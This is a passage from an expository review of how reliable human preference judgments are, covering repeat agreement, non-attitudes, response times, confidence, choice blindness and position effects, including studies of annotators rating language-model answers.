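where r is the repeat agreement. The result is about 0.71 for slight preferences and 0.85 for strong ones. The calculation keeps the formula's assumptions of independent judgments and an unchanging p, and also treats p as equal for all pairs in a group. Memory of the earlier choice would make both estimates too high.

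The formula also assumes a choice between two options, but these participants could call a tie. If someone slightly preferred one answer and then called the pair a tie three days later, that counted as disagreement, although it is a smaller change than switching sides. Ties made up 18% of the judgments in the main dataset. If ties were equally common in the second session, participants who had a slight preference the first time and did not call a tie the second time chose the same side about 71% of the time.

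The groups differ in the expected direction, but the samples are too small to establish a real difference. An approximate 95% confidence interval for the gap of 15 percentage points runs from −7 to 37. It is probably too narrow, because it treats the 75 judgments as independent when they came from ten people. For slight preferences alone, the interval runs from about 41% to 75%, so the second choices could have been random.

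The researchers responded by using only strong preferences to train and test a model that predicts which answer a person will prefer. They describe its accuracy of 72.8% as approaching the retest agreement of 73.9%. There may be much more room for improvement than this comparison suggests, because a retest compares two noisy choices and a prediction has to match only one. Under the formula's assumptions, a model that always named the answer a person favoured would be right about 85% of the time.

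### Do some ratings reflect no preference?

Low repeat agreement could also mean that people have no preference to report. The political scientist Philip Converse made this argument about surveys in 1964, after finding that people's answers to the same political questions at different times were only weakly correlated on several issues. Researchers call an answer with no opinion behind it a non-attitude. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many of the human ratings used to train language models are non-attitudes, and that developers should check for them before deciding how to combine ratings.

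One study searched two datasets for pairs of similar items scored by the same person. In PRISM, people scored chatbot responses out of 100, and in PluriHarms, they scored how harmful prompts were. The study counted a pair as inconsistent if its two scores differed by at least 15 points, which was true of 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%).

These figures are not reversal rates, because most of the matched items were not identical. In 70 of the 136 inconsistent pairs in PRISM, the prompts were identical but the responses differed, so the annotator may have had good reason to score them differently. The PluriHarms figure comes from only seven pairs of prompts, and Ghafouri and colleagues judged that one prompt was more harmful than the other in four of them. On the three pairs they considered equivalent, scores differed by more than 15 points in 29% of cases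 and by more than 30 points in 17%. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help bypassing a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version.

The clearest evidence is 44 cases in PRISM in which a person gave different scores to identical responses from the same model to the same prompt. One person scored a chatbot's reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. But Ghafouri and colleagues selected these cases because the scores differed by at least 15 points, so they show that large inconsistencies occur but not how often people gave the same score twice.

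Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of the 44 as non-attitudes and 14 as preferences that people had constructed on the spot. The classification depended partly on whether the researchers could imagine anyone having a stable preference about the content. They report that every inconsistency about generic content, such as greetings, was a non-attitude, but this follows largely from the criteria. An annotator could prefer a warm greeting to a stiff one and still answer inconsistently, through carelessness or by using the scale differently on different days.

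A defender of random utility would say that the theory already covers non-attitudes. Someone who chooses A 75% of the time has a weak preference for A, and someone with no preference has a utility difference of zero and chooses A half the time. With enough data, the random choices of people with no preference would cancel out, making training less efficient without teaching the model a false preference. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that choosing A 75% of the time can be a weak preference, and that it can be reasonable to train on weak preferences. But they object that random-utility models don't distinguish an absent preference from answers that change systematically with wording or presentation order.

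They are right about systematic changes. If a wording pushes most people's scores the same way, collecting more scores will not remove the effect. They also report that less consistent annotators in PluriHarms gave harm scores about 13 points lower on average, and that removing the least consistent ones changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. They take this as evidence against treating inconsistency as symmetric noise. But someone who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, and someone who answers at random will average near the middle of the scale. If most of the prompts were harmful, either could produce the correlation between consistency and harm scores.

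The case for a separate category of absent preferences is weaker, at least for choices between two answers. Someone who considers two answers equally good and someone who has no opinion may both choose at random. An experimenter couldn't tell them apart by repeating the question, but could by improving one answer, for example by correcting a factual error. The person who had found the answers equally good should then start to favour the corrected one, while the person with no opinion would continue to choose at random.

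## Predicting reversals from response time and confidence

Researchers usually ask a question only once, so they can't see whether the person would give the same answer again. But they can record how long the person took and ask how confident the person feels. If slow or unsure choices tend to be between options with nearly equal utility, either measure should help predict reversals.

The inference from time to closeness runs as follows.

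1. People choose more slowly when their preference is weaker.
2. Nothing else that affects response time differs between the choices.
3. People make all the choices by the same process.
4. Therefore, the slower choice was between options closer in utility.

In *Revealed strength of preference*, Konovalov and Krajbich (2019) give the example of Anne and Bob, who both choose $40 in two weeks over $25 today. Anne takes five seconds and Bob takes ten. Anne is probably more patient than Bob, because she seems to have found the later payment more attractive.

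In principle, the inference works even if nobody sees the choices. Suppose Anne and Bob both take five seconds on that question. When the later payment rises to $50, Anne takes six seconds and Bob takes four. The larger payment makes the choice easier for someone who already wanted to wait and harder for someone who wanted the money today, so Bob is probably the patient one.

### Response times in three kinds of choice

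Konovalov and Krajbich tested the inference on four sets of data.

| Choice | People | Questions | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sure amount or a gamble that could lose money, with questions adapted to earlier answers | 61 | 30 | None |
| The same kind of choice, with fixed questions | 39 | 138, each asked twice | None |
| $25 today or up to $54 in 7 to 200 days | 41 | 108, each asked twice | 3 seconds |
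| Two ways of dividing money with a stranger | 30 | 120 | 10 seconds |

Konovalov and Krajbich used each person's choices to estimate a single number describing their preferences in each kind of tradeoff, such as how heavily they weigh losses or how impatient they are. Each question has an indifference point, the value of that number at which someone would find the two options equally good. For example, if a payment of x dollars after D days is worth x/(1 + kD) today, someone with k = 0.02 is indifferent between $25 today and $40 in 30 days. (Their paper gives 0.0125, which does not solve their equation.) They used the distance between a person's number and the indifference point as a proxy for preference strength.

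In every dataset, average response time peaked where that distance was zero. The estimates used only choices, so the method did not force response times to peak there. This supports the first premise for gambles, delayed payments and sharing.

Response time on a single question was also related to a person's loss aversion. Everyone in the adaptive experiment was first asked whether to accept an even chance of winning $12 or losing $7.50. Someone who weighs losses 1.6 times as heavily as gains would be indifferent. Of the 61 people, 44 refused the gamble, and those who refused more slowly tended to be less averse to losses in the experiment as a whole (rank correlation 0.43). The correlation was about as strong among the 17 who accepted, but that group was too small for a clear result.

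The same approach worked on questions that most people answered the same way. Among those who gave the popular answer, slower people tended to have preferences closer to the point where they would have switched, with rank correlations of 0.50 to 0.84 in groups of 19 to 26 people. Konovalov and Krajbich point out that this affects privacy. If nearly everyone in a town favours one candidate, a voter who spends a long time in the booth may reveal their dissent.

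### Why slow choices are more informative than fast ones

Konovalov and Krajbich found that long response times occurred almost only near indifference, while short ones occurred at every preference strength. They therefore estimated each person's preferences from response times alone, by averaging the indifference points of the slowest tenth of that person's choices. These estimates correlated with estimates from the choices themselves at 0.44 to 0.71. Averaging a random tenth of the choices had no such predictive value.

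The drift-diffusion model explains the asymmetry. With k, b and σ equal to 1, a decision time of t is

cosh(Δ) · exp(−Δ²t/2)

times as likely when the utility difference is Δ as it is at an exact tie, where cosh is the hyperbolic cosine. For very short times, this ratio approaches cosh(Δ), which is 3.8 when Δ = 2. For long times, it falls towards zero. A fast choice can therefore favour Δ = 2 over a tie by a factor of at most 3.8, but a slow choice can favour a tie by any factor.

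The table applies the formula to a set of pairs, half of them exact ties and half with Δ = 2. The last column gives the probability that a person who faces the same pair again and decides independently will reverse their choice.

| Decision time | Probability that the pair was a tie | Probability of a reversal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 30% | 18% |
| 0.5 | 42% | 23% |
| 1 | 66% | 34% |
| 2 | 94% | 47% |

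The probability of a tie never falls below 21%, however fast the choice. The figures also depend on how common ties are. If only one pair in ten were a tie, a decision time of 2 would imply a 62% chance of a tie instead of 94%. Real response times are less informative than this, because a distraction can make any choice slow.

### Slow choices and later reversals

Two of the datasets asked every question twice, so Konovalov and Krajbich could check whether people tended to reverse their slower first choices. In the choices over time, the median response time was 1.36 seconds for first choices that people later reversed and 1.17 seconds for those they repeated. In the risky choices, the medians were 2.36 and 1.40 seconds. The three-second limit may have reduced the first difference.

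Response time still predicted reversals after Konovalov and Krajbich controlled for the estimated utility difference. The estimate comes from a model with one parameter per person, which describes preferences only roughly. Some pairs that the model treats as easy will have been close for the person choosing, and a slow response may reveal this. The result therefore doesn't show that response time carries information beyond the true utility difference. Konovalov and Krajbich add that the same pair can be harder on one occasion than another, and that people may take longer when they choose against an initial leaning, such as one towards risk.

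Practice could also contribute. In the risky task, people answered all 138 questions before any was repeated. First answers given early in the session would tend to be slower, and they may also have been more likely to change.

Changes of mind are more common after slow responses in some experiments and after fast responses in others. In the perception experiment reported in *Changes-of-mind in the absence of new post-decision evidence*, people changed their minds more often after slow responses, even when stimulus strength was held constant. The paper notes that earlier studies had linked changes of mind to fast responses, and suggests that task differences may explain the conflict. If people sometimes answer before they have taken in the evidence, their fastest answers will be among the least reliable.

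### When other influences differ

The second premise is often false. People speed up with practice, and they choose faster between two good options than between two poor ones. Konovalov and Krajbich excluded the adaptive experiment when they tried to estimate preferences from response time alone, because its questions moved closer to each person's indifference point as the session went on. That should have slowed people down, but practice was speeding them up at the same time.

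Response time can be a misleading predictor of consistency because it can also depend on how much the options are worth overall. In *Decision makers consider all options in choice triplets*, people choosing among three options were faster and more consistent when the best option was further ahead of the second-best. They were also faster when the options were worth more on average, but no more consistent.

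Lee and Coricelli (2020), in *An Empirical Test of the Role of Value Certainty in Decision Making*, argue that the difficulty of a choice depends on how certain people are of each option's value, as well as on the distance between the values. If so, a choice could be slow because the person was unsure of the values, even if they were far apart. The three-option experiment only weakly supports this idea. People who were more certain of the values tended to choose slightly faster, but the trend was not statistically significant, and certainty had no clear relation to consistency.

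Response times are also hard to compare between people. Bob may take longer than Anne because he reads more slowly or wants to be surer before he answers, so it is safer to compare a person's response time with their own times on similar questions.

### When people decide in different ways

A fast choice may come from a strong preference or from hardly thinking about the question. Recalde, Riedl and Vesterlund (2016) tested this with public-good games, where players decide how much money to put into a shared fund. They designed some games so that one contribution earned a player the most whatever the others did, and varied whether that amount was low or high. Fast players gave more than slow ones when it was low and less when it was high. They largely ignored the incentives and made more mistakes, so their speed was not evidence that they strongly preferred to be generous.

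The cognitive reflection test works in a similar way, using puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. When asked what the ball costs, many people say ten cents, but the correct answer is five. In *Thinking fast, thinking badly*, Jimenez, Rodriguez-Lara and colleagues (2017) found that people gave wrong answers faster than right ones.

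Thinking for longer can also change what people want. In *Please Take a Minute*, Kessler, Kivimaki and colleagues (2023) found that, over a minute of deliberation, people making choices that affected others came to put more weight on the total benefit to everyone involved. Someone could therefore answer one way after five seconds and the other way after a minute without finding the options close at either time. If they think for longer the second time they face the question, a reversal would not be evidence of a near-tie.

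### Could slow choices be careful ones?

Konovalov and Krajbich acknowledge that two researchers could read the same long response time in opposite ways. One might conclude that the person had thought carefully and was well informed, and the other that the person had no evidence either way.

In the drift-diffusion model, slow choices can be either more or less consistent than fast ones. Deciding more carefully (a higher boundary) makes choices slower and more consistent, while a smaller utility difference makes them slower and less consistent. Comparing the consistency of slow and fast choices therefore shows which effect dominates.

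Konovalov and Krajbich split each person's choices into a faster and a slower half and checked how often the choices in each half matched the person's estimated preferences.

| Choice | Faster half | Slower half |
|---|---|---|
| Gambles | 89% | 80% |
| Choices over time | 79% | 71% |
| Sharing, when the other person gets more | 94% | 88% |
| Sharing, when the chooser gets more | 96% | 90% |

The slower half was less consistent every time. If people had been slow mainly because they were being careful, the slower half should have been more consistent. This suggests that in these tasks, the closeness of the options in utility affected an individual's response times more than care did. The cognitive reflection test gives the opposite result because the quick answer to each puzzle is wrong.

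This doesn't mean that people would choose better if they hurried, since the extra time may still help them with a close choice.

Response times need more careful interpretation when we compare different people. In the drift-diffusion model with k = σ = 1, suppose that two people each take 1.5 units of time to decide, one with a boundary of 1 and the other with a boundary of 2. An exact tie makes that time most likely for the first person, while a utility difference of about 1.3 makes it most likely for the second. The same slow response is therefore evidence of a near-tie for the first person and of a clear preference for the second.

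People seem to make this adjustment intuitively. In *A rational model of people's inferences about others' preferences* (Gates, Callaway and colleagues, 2021), 415 people watched videos of someone taking three to nine seconds to choose between two bowls. Viewers rated the person's preference about 2.9 points weaker on a 50-point scale for each extra second. In further experiments, viewers also took into account whether the person was being cautious or careless. Gates and colleagues explain this with a drift-diffusion model in which cautious people have a higher boundary, so a quick choice is much better evidence of a strong preference when the person is cautious than when they are careless. The experiments do not show whether viewers' interpretations of response times are correct.

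### Revealing a preference without assuming a noise distribution

Response times can also help identify which option has the higher average utility. Without any restriction on the shape of the noise, we can't tell this from choice frequencies alone. Suppose that in ten choices, A is ahead by 1 unit of utility six times and B is ahead by 3 units the other four. The person chooses A 60% of the time, so we would normally conclude that they prefer A, but B is better on average by 0.6 units.

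In *Time will tell*, the economists Carlos Alós-Ferrer, Ernst Fehr and Nick Netzer prove that response times can solve this problem. They assume that people choose faster when the utility difference they experience at that moment, including noise, is larger. In the example, the four choices of B would then be faster than the six choices of A, a sign that the majority choice might be misleading.

Their theorem gives a simple test. Let p be the probability of choosing A, and let F_A(t) and F_B(t) be the shares of A choices and B choices that the person makes within time t. The person's average utility for A is at least as high as for B if

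p · F_A(t) ≥ (1 − p) · F_B(t) for every t.

In other words, the person must have chosen A at least as often as B within every time limit. This is easier to satisfy the more often the person chooses A, so it can hold even if choices of B are somewhat faster.

A small example shows why the test works. Suppose that the six choices of A take 1, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 seconds, and the four choices of B take 2, 3, 4 and 6. At every moment, the count for A is at least as high as the count for B. We can therefore match each choice of B with a different choice of A that was at least as fast. In each matched pair, A's advantage on one occasion is at least as large as B's advantage on the other, so the two utility differences add up to zero or more. The two choices of A left over also favour A, so the average must favour A. (The theorem applies to long-run frequencies, which ten choices would estimate poorly.)

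The test requires no assumption about the shape of the noise, but response time must depend on the utility difference in the same way for both options. If people can press the right-hand key faster than the left-hand one, choices of the option on the right will look more decisive than they are. Random variation in response times is less of a problem. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer show that the test still identifies the preferred option under standard models such as logit and probit when response times contain extra noise unrelated to utility. The same is true when a drift-diffusion model with a constant or falling boundary generates the data.

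The paper also gives a more realistic example of misleading choices. Someone chooses between $1 for sure and a 1-in-20 chance of $20. Their utility for x dollars is x^α, where α varies between occasions and is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.4 to 1.4. They choose the lottery only when α is above 1, which is 40% of the time. But the lottery's utility advantage can then reach 2.31, while the sure dollar's advantage never exceeds 0.83. On average, the lottery's utility is higher by about 0.05.

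However, that average depends on how we scale utility. Under the formula, $1 has a utility of 1 for every α. If we instead give $20 a utility of 1 for every α, the person makes the same choices, but the sure dollar is now better on average by about 0.05. The theorem assumes that response times depend on the same scale we use to compute the average. If that is the first scale, the fastest choices would all be for the lottery, and the test would be inconclusive. If it is the second, the fastest choices would all be for the sure dollar, and the test result would favour the sure dollar. Response times could therefore distinguish the two scales, but only if one of them determines how quickly the person chooses.

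If the noise is symmetric, response times can also rank options that a person has never compared. In an example from Gates and colleagues, a friend quickly chooses a film over a hike but hesitates before choosing the film over a museum, so she probably prefers the museum to the hike. When choices vary, comparing average times could give the wrong ranking, and Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer show which times to compare instead. Suppose she chooses the film over the hike 80% of the time. The utility difference is then below zero on 20% of occasions, so by symmetry it is more than twice its average on another 20%. Those occasions produce the fastest quarter of her choices of the film, so the cut-off time for that quarter corresponds to twice the average utility difference. If she chooses the film over the museum 60% of the time, the matching cut-off is the one for the fastest two-thirds of those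 choices. She prefers the option with the slower cut-off.

Researchers have since used response times to study group preferences. Alos Ferrer and Garagnani (2025), in *Who Likes It More?*, apply them to survey answers and measure biases in how people respond. Group preferences are harder to measure this way because if one option's supporters happen to read faster, their preferences will look stronger.

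### Confidence

Asking people how sure they are is more direct than timing them. In *Confidence in value-based choice* (2013), De Martino, Fleming and colleagues had 20 hungry people choose between snacks in a brain scanner and rate their confidence after each choice. The participants then bid for each snack under rules that rewarded honest bids, which gave a separate measure of its value.

The difference between the two bids explained only about 18% of the variation in a person's confidence. The rest was not just noise in the ratings, because choices matched the bids better when confidence was high. Nearly everyone's confidence ratings were also similar when the same pair came up again, even after the researchers controlled for the difference between the bids.

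Each pair appeared twice, with the snacks on opposite sides, and participants reversed 14.7% of their choices. Their initial confidence averaged 211 on the choices they later reversed and 340 on those they repeated, in the study's arbitrary units. Confidence still predicted reversals after De Martino and colleagues controlled for the difference between the bids. As with response time, part of this relationship may reflect error in the measure of value.

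Later studies found the same link. Folke, Jacobsen and colleagues (2017), in *Explicit representation of confidence informs future value-based decisions*, report that people were more likely to change their minds about a pair when they had been less confident the first time. The effect was larger in people whose confidence ratings were more accurate. Bulley et al. (2022), in *Intertemporal choice reflects value comparison rather than self-control*, found that people choosing between earlier and later rewards changed their minds more often when they had been unsure of their first choice. A manipulation designed to make people more patient also shifted choices more easily when people had been unsure of them.

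Perception experiments avoid the problem of measuring value because the experimenter controls how different the stimuli are. *Neural Mechanisms Underlying Metacognitive Processes in Sequential Decision-Making* divided trials into high and low confidence separately at each level of stimulus difference. People changed their minds on 12.0% of high-confidence trials and 20.5% of low-confidence ones. Confidence therefore helped predict later changes of mind even after accounting for the stimulus difference.

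It is less clear whether confidence predicts reversals better than response time does, or improves predictions based on response time. People are usually more confident when they choose quickly, but De Martino and colleagues did not include response time in their analysis of reversals, and Konovalov and Krajbich did not analyse confidence. The closest evidence comes from *Confidence drives a neural confirmation bias*, in which researchers altered a visual display so that people felt more confident without becoming faster or more accurate. People whose confidence rose more changed their minds less (r = −0.69), even after controlling for any effects on accuracy and speed. But the researchers did not choose whose confidence would rise most, so those people may also have differed in other ways.

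That experiment also suggests that confidence may influence later choices as well as reflect how close the first choice was. If people repeat an answer because they remember feeling sure of it, confidence will predict consistency even when it is misplaced.

De Martino and colleagues explain their results with a model that keeps a separate total of evidence for each option. Confidence depends on the gap between the two totals at the moment of choice. Noise makes this gap vary between occasions, so confidence can vary even when the two snacks and their values stay the same. The basic drift-diffusion model has only one total, which is always at the boundary when the person chooses. Confidence could then vary only if people also took something else into account, such as how long they had been deciding.

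### Choice blindness

Studies of confidence suggest that people know something about how reliable their choices are, but experiments on choice blindness suggest that they can be bad at noticing what they chose. In these experiments, people choose between two options, and the experimenter then secretly presents the rejected one as their choice. When Swedish researchers did this with photographs of faces in 2005, people failed to notice 87% of the swaps.

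*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tried this with language-model answers. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of answers. For four of the pairs, Wu then showed them the answer they had rejected, told them they had chosen it as the better one, and asked them to explain why. Participants didn't point out the swap in 91% of the 200 cases, and 39 of the 50 never pointed one out. One participant chose an explanation of how the planet Venus came to be associated with Lucifer, then, after the swap, praised the accuracy of the rejected answer, which called Lucifer a planet.

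The 91% figure overstates how often people accepted the swapped answer. Wu counted a swap as detected only if the person wrote in their explanation that the answer was the wrong one. Language models classified the explanations into four groups, and Wu checked the classifications.

| Explanation | Share of swaps |
|---|---|
| Said that the answer was not the one selected | 9.0% |
| Described the answer originally chosen | 34.5% |
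| Described the swapped answer | 21.0% |
| Too vague to tell | 35.5% |

People clearly defended a rejected answer in only about a fifth of cases. In another third, they described the answer they had actually chosen, perhaps because they wrote from memory without rereading the page. Some may also have noticed a swap and not bothered to report it. Nine people who had pointed out none of their four swaps later described the manipulation in a questionnaire.

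The experiment still gives good reason to distrust people's explanations of their choices. If people can plausibly explain a choice they never made, a plausible explanation is weak evidence of what led to a real one. The experiment also shows that people may not correct an interface that attributes the wrong choice to them.

It does not show that the choices were near-ties. Wu did not analyse how strongly people preferred the answers they chose or ask them to compare the same pairs again. The page displayed only one answer, so to spot a swap, people had to read it and remember which text they had picked. Someone with a strong preference could fail to do that. Wu reports that choice blindness depends on preference strength, but this result comes from language models acting as judges. Wu also counted a model's preference as strong whenever the model agreed with an existing human label, which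 measures agreement with the label rather than strength of preference.

The figure is not an error rate for training data either, because the swaps took place after participants had chosen, and an annotation system would already have recorded the answers they preferred. Missed swaps could still affect later judgments. Wu cites an earlier study in which people's later choices between faces shifted after such a swap.

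These results are compatible with the confidence studies. People rate their confidence immediately after choosing, when they may still have a sense of how hard the decision was. Noticing a swap depends on attention and on memory for the text. A person could correctly report that they felt unsure and, a minute later, fail to recognise which answer they had picked.

An experimenter could test whether choice blindness is related to near-ties by recording confidence before each swap and repeating some unswapped pairs later. If people mostly missed swaps on the kinds of pair where they were unsure and often reversed their choices, a missed swap would suggest that the two options were close in utility. If they missed swaps just as often on the kinds of pair they judged confidently and consistently, inattention would be the better explanation.

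## Position and order effects in close comparisons

A position effect is a tendency to choose an option because of where or when it appears, such as on the right of a screen or second in a sequence. Noise averages out over many judgments, but a position effect biases them in the same direction for as long as the order stays the same. Collecting more judgments in that order makes the estimate more precise without removing the bias.

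### A position term in the choice curve

The simplest model adds a constant β to the utility difference. If A is in the favoured position,

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(Δ + β)/s)),

and if A is in the other position, β is subtracted instead. The table uses β = 0.2 and s = 1.

| Utility difference Δ | No position effect | A in the favoured position | A in the other position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
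| 0.1 | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.86 |

The choice curve is steepest at a tie, so the same β adds five percentage points to the choice probability there but only two at Δ = 2. Position can therefore affect choices more in close comparisons even if β is constant.

If A is better by less than β and sits in the unfavoured position, people choose the worse option more often than not. In this example, that happens only on pairs where A would win less than 55% of the time without the position effect. Majority votes magnify the problem. At an exact tie, the option in the favoured position wins 55% of the time with one label, 57% with a majority vote of three labels, and 84% with a majority vote of 101.

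### What swapping the order reveals

Researchers can separate the utility difference Δ from the position effect β by showing the same pair in both orders. Suppose people choose A 75% of the time in one position and 60% in the other. The log-odds of choosing A, ln(p/(1 − p)), are 1.10 and 0.41. Their average, 0.75, is Δ/s, and half the gap between them, 0.35, is β/s, where s is the noise scale. Without a position effect, people would choose A 68% of the time.

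A single reversal after a swap is weak evidence of a position effect, because noise also causes reversals. The overall reversal rate is also insensitive to position effects. If p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of choosing A in the two orders, and choices are independent, then swapping the order lowers the probability of choosing the same option both times by (p₁ − p₂)², compared with repeating the pair in the same order. With β = 0.2, this probability falls only from 50.5% to 49.5% at a tie.

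The direction of the reversals is more informative. Someone who chooses the other option after the positions are swapped has picked the same position twice. In the logistic model, the odds that it was the favoured position are exp(2β/s), whatever Δ is. For β = 0.2, they are about 3 to 2. A researcher can therefore pool easy and hard pairs and count how often people picked each position twice.

### Biased starting points and biased drift

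In the drift-diffusion model, an option's position can move the starting point of X towards that option's boundary. It can also add a constant c to the drift, as if people read the evidence as more favourable to that option. This drift bias produces exactly the choice curve above, with β = c/k.

Choices alone barely distinguish a shift in the starting point from a constant addition to the drift. With k, b and σ equal to 1, either starting X at 0.1 or adding 0.1 to the drift raises the choice of the favoured option at a tie from 50% to 55%. At Δ = 1, the starting-point shift raises it from 88.1% to 90.6%, and the addition to the drift raises it to 90.0%.

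A head start and a biased drift are easier to tell apart using response times. A head start matters most in quick decisions, because accumulated noise outweighs it in slower ones, while a biased drift continues to favour one position for as long as the decision lasts. The table shows how often a person choosing between two equal options picks the favoured position, by response time.

| Decision time | Biased starting point | Biased drift |
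|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 65% | 55% |
| 0.5 | 55% | 55% |
| 1 | 51% | 55% |
| 2 | 50% | 55% |

*Choice history biases subsequent evidence accumulation* (Urai, de Gee and colleagues, 2019) used this kind of comparison to study why people tend to repeat or alternate their previous answer. Across six sets of perception data, the tendency persisted in slow responses, and differences between people in this tendency followed differences in drift bias. A starting-point bias fitted better in *How prior preferences determine decision-making frames and biases in the human brain* (Lopez-Persem, Domenech and Pessiglione, 2016), in which 24 people chose between items from two categories, such as jazz and rock albums. When participants had rated two items equally, they chose the one from their generally preferred category about 66% of the time, and the bias was larger in faster choices. They knew the categories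 before they saw the items, so they could favour one in advance. Both mechanisms clearly occur, but neither study measured the effect of position.

Position effects, like other variation in the drift rate, can also make errors slower than correct choices. Suppose that Δ = 1 and that position adds 0.5 to the drift towards the better option in one order and subtracts 0.5 in the other. Within each order, errors take as long as correct choices, but across both orders combined, errors take 0.88 on average and correct choices take 0.74. *Different Forms of Variability Could Explain a Difference* describes this effect of pooling left and right targets.

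In *The Interaction Between Elapsed Time and Decision Accuracy*, accuracy rose more steeply with response time in rats that favoured one side. The paper suggests that one reason is a biased starting point, which makes errors fast. A biased starting point can't fully explain the rise, because accuracy also rose with response time in unbiased rats that almost never made mistakes on easy trials.

### Time-order errors

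Order effects are among the oldest findings in psychophysics. As *A perceptual glitch in serial perception generates temporal distortions* recounts, Gustav Fechner noticed in 1860 that people's comparisons of two weights depended on which they lifted first. Researchers have since found such time-order errors in judgments of loudness, brightness and taste.

One explanation for the time-order error is that people favour one answer when they guess. Another is that order changes how large the stimuli seem. *Sensation weighting in duration discrimination* (Hellström, Patching and Rammsayer, 2020) cites experiments that varied the question, for example by asking whether the second stimulus was greater or smaller than the first. The time-order error hardly changed, which a preference for one answer would not easily explain.

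Hellström and colleagues propose that people blend each stimulus with a remembered typical level, and that this level may get more weight in the first stimulus than in the second. Suppose both intervals last 1,000 milliseconds and the remembered level is 900. If people give the first interval and the remembered level weights of 0.5 each, the first seems to last 950 milliseconds. If they give the second interval a weight of 0.8 and the remembered level 0.2, the second seems to last 980, and so seems longer than the first although the two are equal. With the same weights, if both had lasted 800 milliseconds, the first would have seemed longer. The size and direction of the order effect in this model depend on the stimuli, so a constant β can't represent it. Averaging a pair's perceived difference over both orders still removes the order effect.

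In two experiments by Hellström and colleagues, people judged which of two intervals was longer. Bursts of noise filled the intervals in one experiment, and brief flashes marked their ends in the other. At durations where people weighted the two intervals about equally, the estimated bias towards answering "first" was equivalent to about 3.5% of the duration. This bias was small relative to the random variation in people's judgments, since they needed a difference of about 12% for the noise bursts and 23% for the flashes to answer correctly 75% of the time. For one-second intervals, people gave the second interval more weight, and the fitted model implies a bias towards answering "second".

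Schumacher and Voss (2023), in *Duration discrimination*, combined this kind of weighting with a drift-diffusion model and used it to refit data from 42 people who had compared intervals with a 500-millisecond standard. The second interval influenced the drift about twice as much as the first for sounds, and about one and a half times as much for visual stimuli. The length of the first interval had little effect on the starting point. The model predicted choices well but missed some patterns in the response times, so the results are stronger evidence for unequal weights than for the details of the decision process.

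*Internal reference updating in visual duration discrimination* describes a related model in which people compare the second stimulus with a running average of the first stimulus and those from earlier trials. Someone comparing two long answers might likewise remember the first less precisely than the second, but the duration experiments don't test that.

### Identical goods

When goods are identical, researchers know that Δ is zero without measuring it. In the best-known example, reported in 1977, the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson asked 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality, without saying that all four were identical. People chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and almost everyone denied its influence when asked directly. Nisbett and Wilson suggested that people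 might look from left to right and hold off choosing until they had seen the later items.

The researchers found the position effect by accident, after trying and failing to influence people's choices through the smell of the garments. Nakajima, Kurokawa and Masutani, in *Right-side Bias in Choosing an Item from Identical Objects*, give the original shares of choices, from left to right, as 12%, 17%, 31% and 40%. The sample was small, and they note that a later replication had mixed results.

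Nakajima and colleagues also counted the gaps on Japanese supermarket shelves that held identical products side by side. When there were two rows, shoppers had taken 738 items from the right and 620 from the left. That corresponds to β = 0.17s, close to the value in the worked example. But a similar study in California found that shoppers favoured the middle row, so the favoured position is not the same everywhere.

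Some of these effects may come from reaching rather than from judging quality. In an earlier experiment, Nakajima and colleagues put a blood-pressure cuff on one arm of each participant, so participants picked up goods with the other hand. People using their right hand took 62% of items from the rightmost of four places, and people using their left hand took 63% from the leftmost. Reaching can't explain the stockings result as easily, because people there said which pair they thought was best.

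### Images that look more alike

White and Peek (2025) found that position bias grew as comparisons became closer. For *The Hubble Image Similarity Project*, they paid 30 people to compare images from the Hubble Space Telescope. Each page showed a reference image on the left and several others, and reviewers picked those that resembled it. Reviewers favoured images placed nearer the reference. White and Peek had placed the images at random, so this preference can't be explained by better matches being placed nearer.

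The bias was strongest in the last of three phases, when all the options closely resembled the reference. White and Peek suspect that reviewers took a nearby image when no option seemed better than the others. But a fixed β would also have more influence on closer comparisons. The pattern fits the model, but the study did not vary closeness alone. The number of options also fell from 15 to 6 to 3, and after the first phase reviewers had to choose the single most similar image instead of marking every similar one.

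### First and second answers from language models

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) report a similar pattern for language-model answers in *HelpSteer2-Preference*. Annotators rated either the first or the second response as slightly better, better or much better, and could not call a tie. Wang and colleagues then averaged the three most similar scores for each pair. The average favored the second response in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%, and showed no preference in the rest. With about 9,000 pairs, this difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

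Most of the gap came from slight preferences, which favoured the second response by 18.5% to 14.8%. The second response won 56% of the slight preferences but only 52% of the stronger ones. The average score that Wang and colleagues report implies that the second response had almost no lead among "much better" verdicts.

Wang and colleagues caution that stronger models may have supplied more of the second responses. Annotators rated the helpfulness of each response separately before comparing the two. The second scored higher in 39.3% of pairs and the first in 33.9%, which is consistent with that possibility. But annotators saw both responses in the same task, so order may have influenced these ratings too.

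The second response's extra wins are concentrated in the slight verdicts, which is some evidence for a position effect. If second responses had been generally better, we would expect them to win more of the "much better" verdicts too. Annotators who picked the second response when they could not decide would add mainly to the slight verdicts. However, stronger models might have written more of the second responses and had an advantage only on pairs of similar quality. Showing the same pairs in the opposite order would distinguish between these explanations.

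In *PARIKSHA*, Watts, Gumma and colleagues (2024) had people compare answers from 30 models in ten Indian languages and repeated 10% of the pairs with the order of the responses swapped. The verdict stayed the same over 90% of the time on average. Each model also appeared equally often as the first and second response, and people showed no particular preference for either position.

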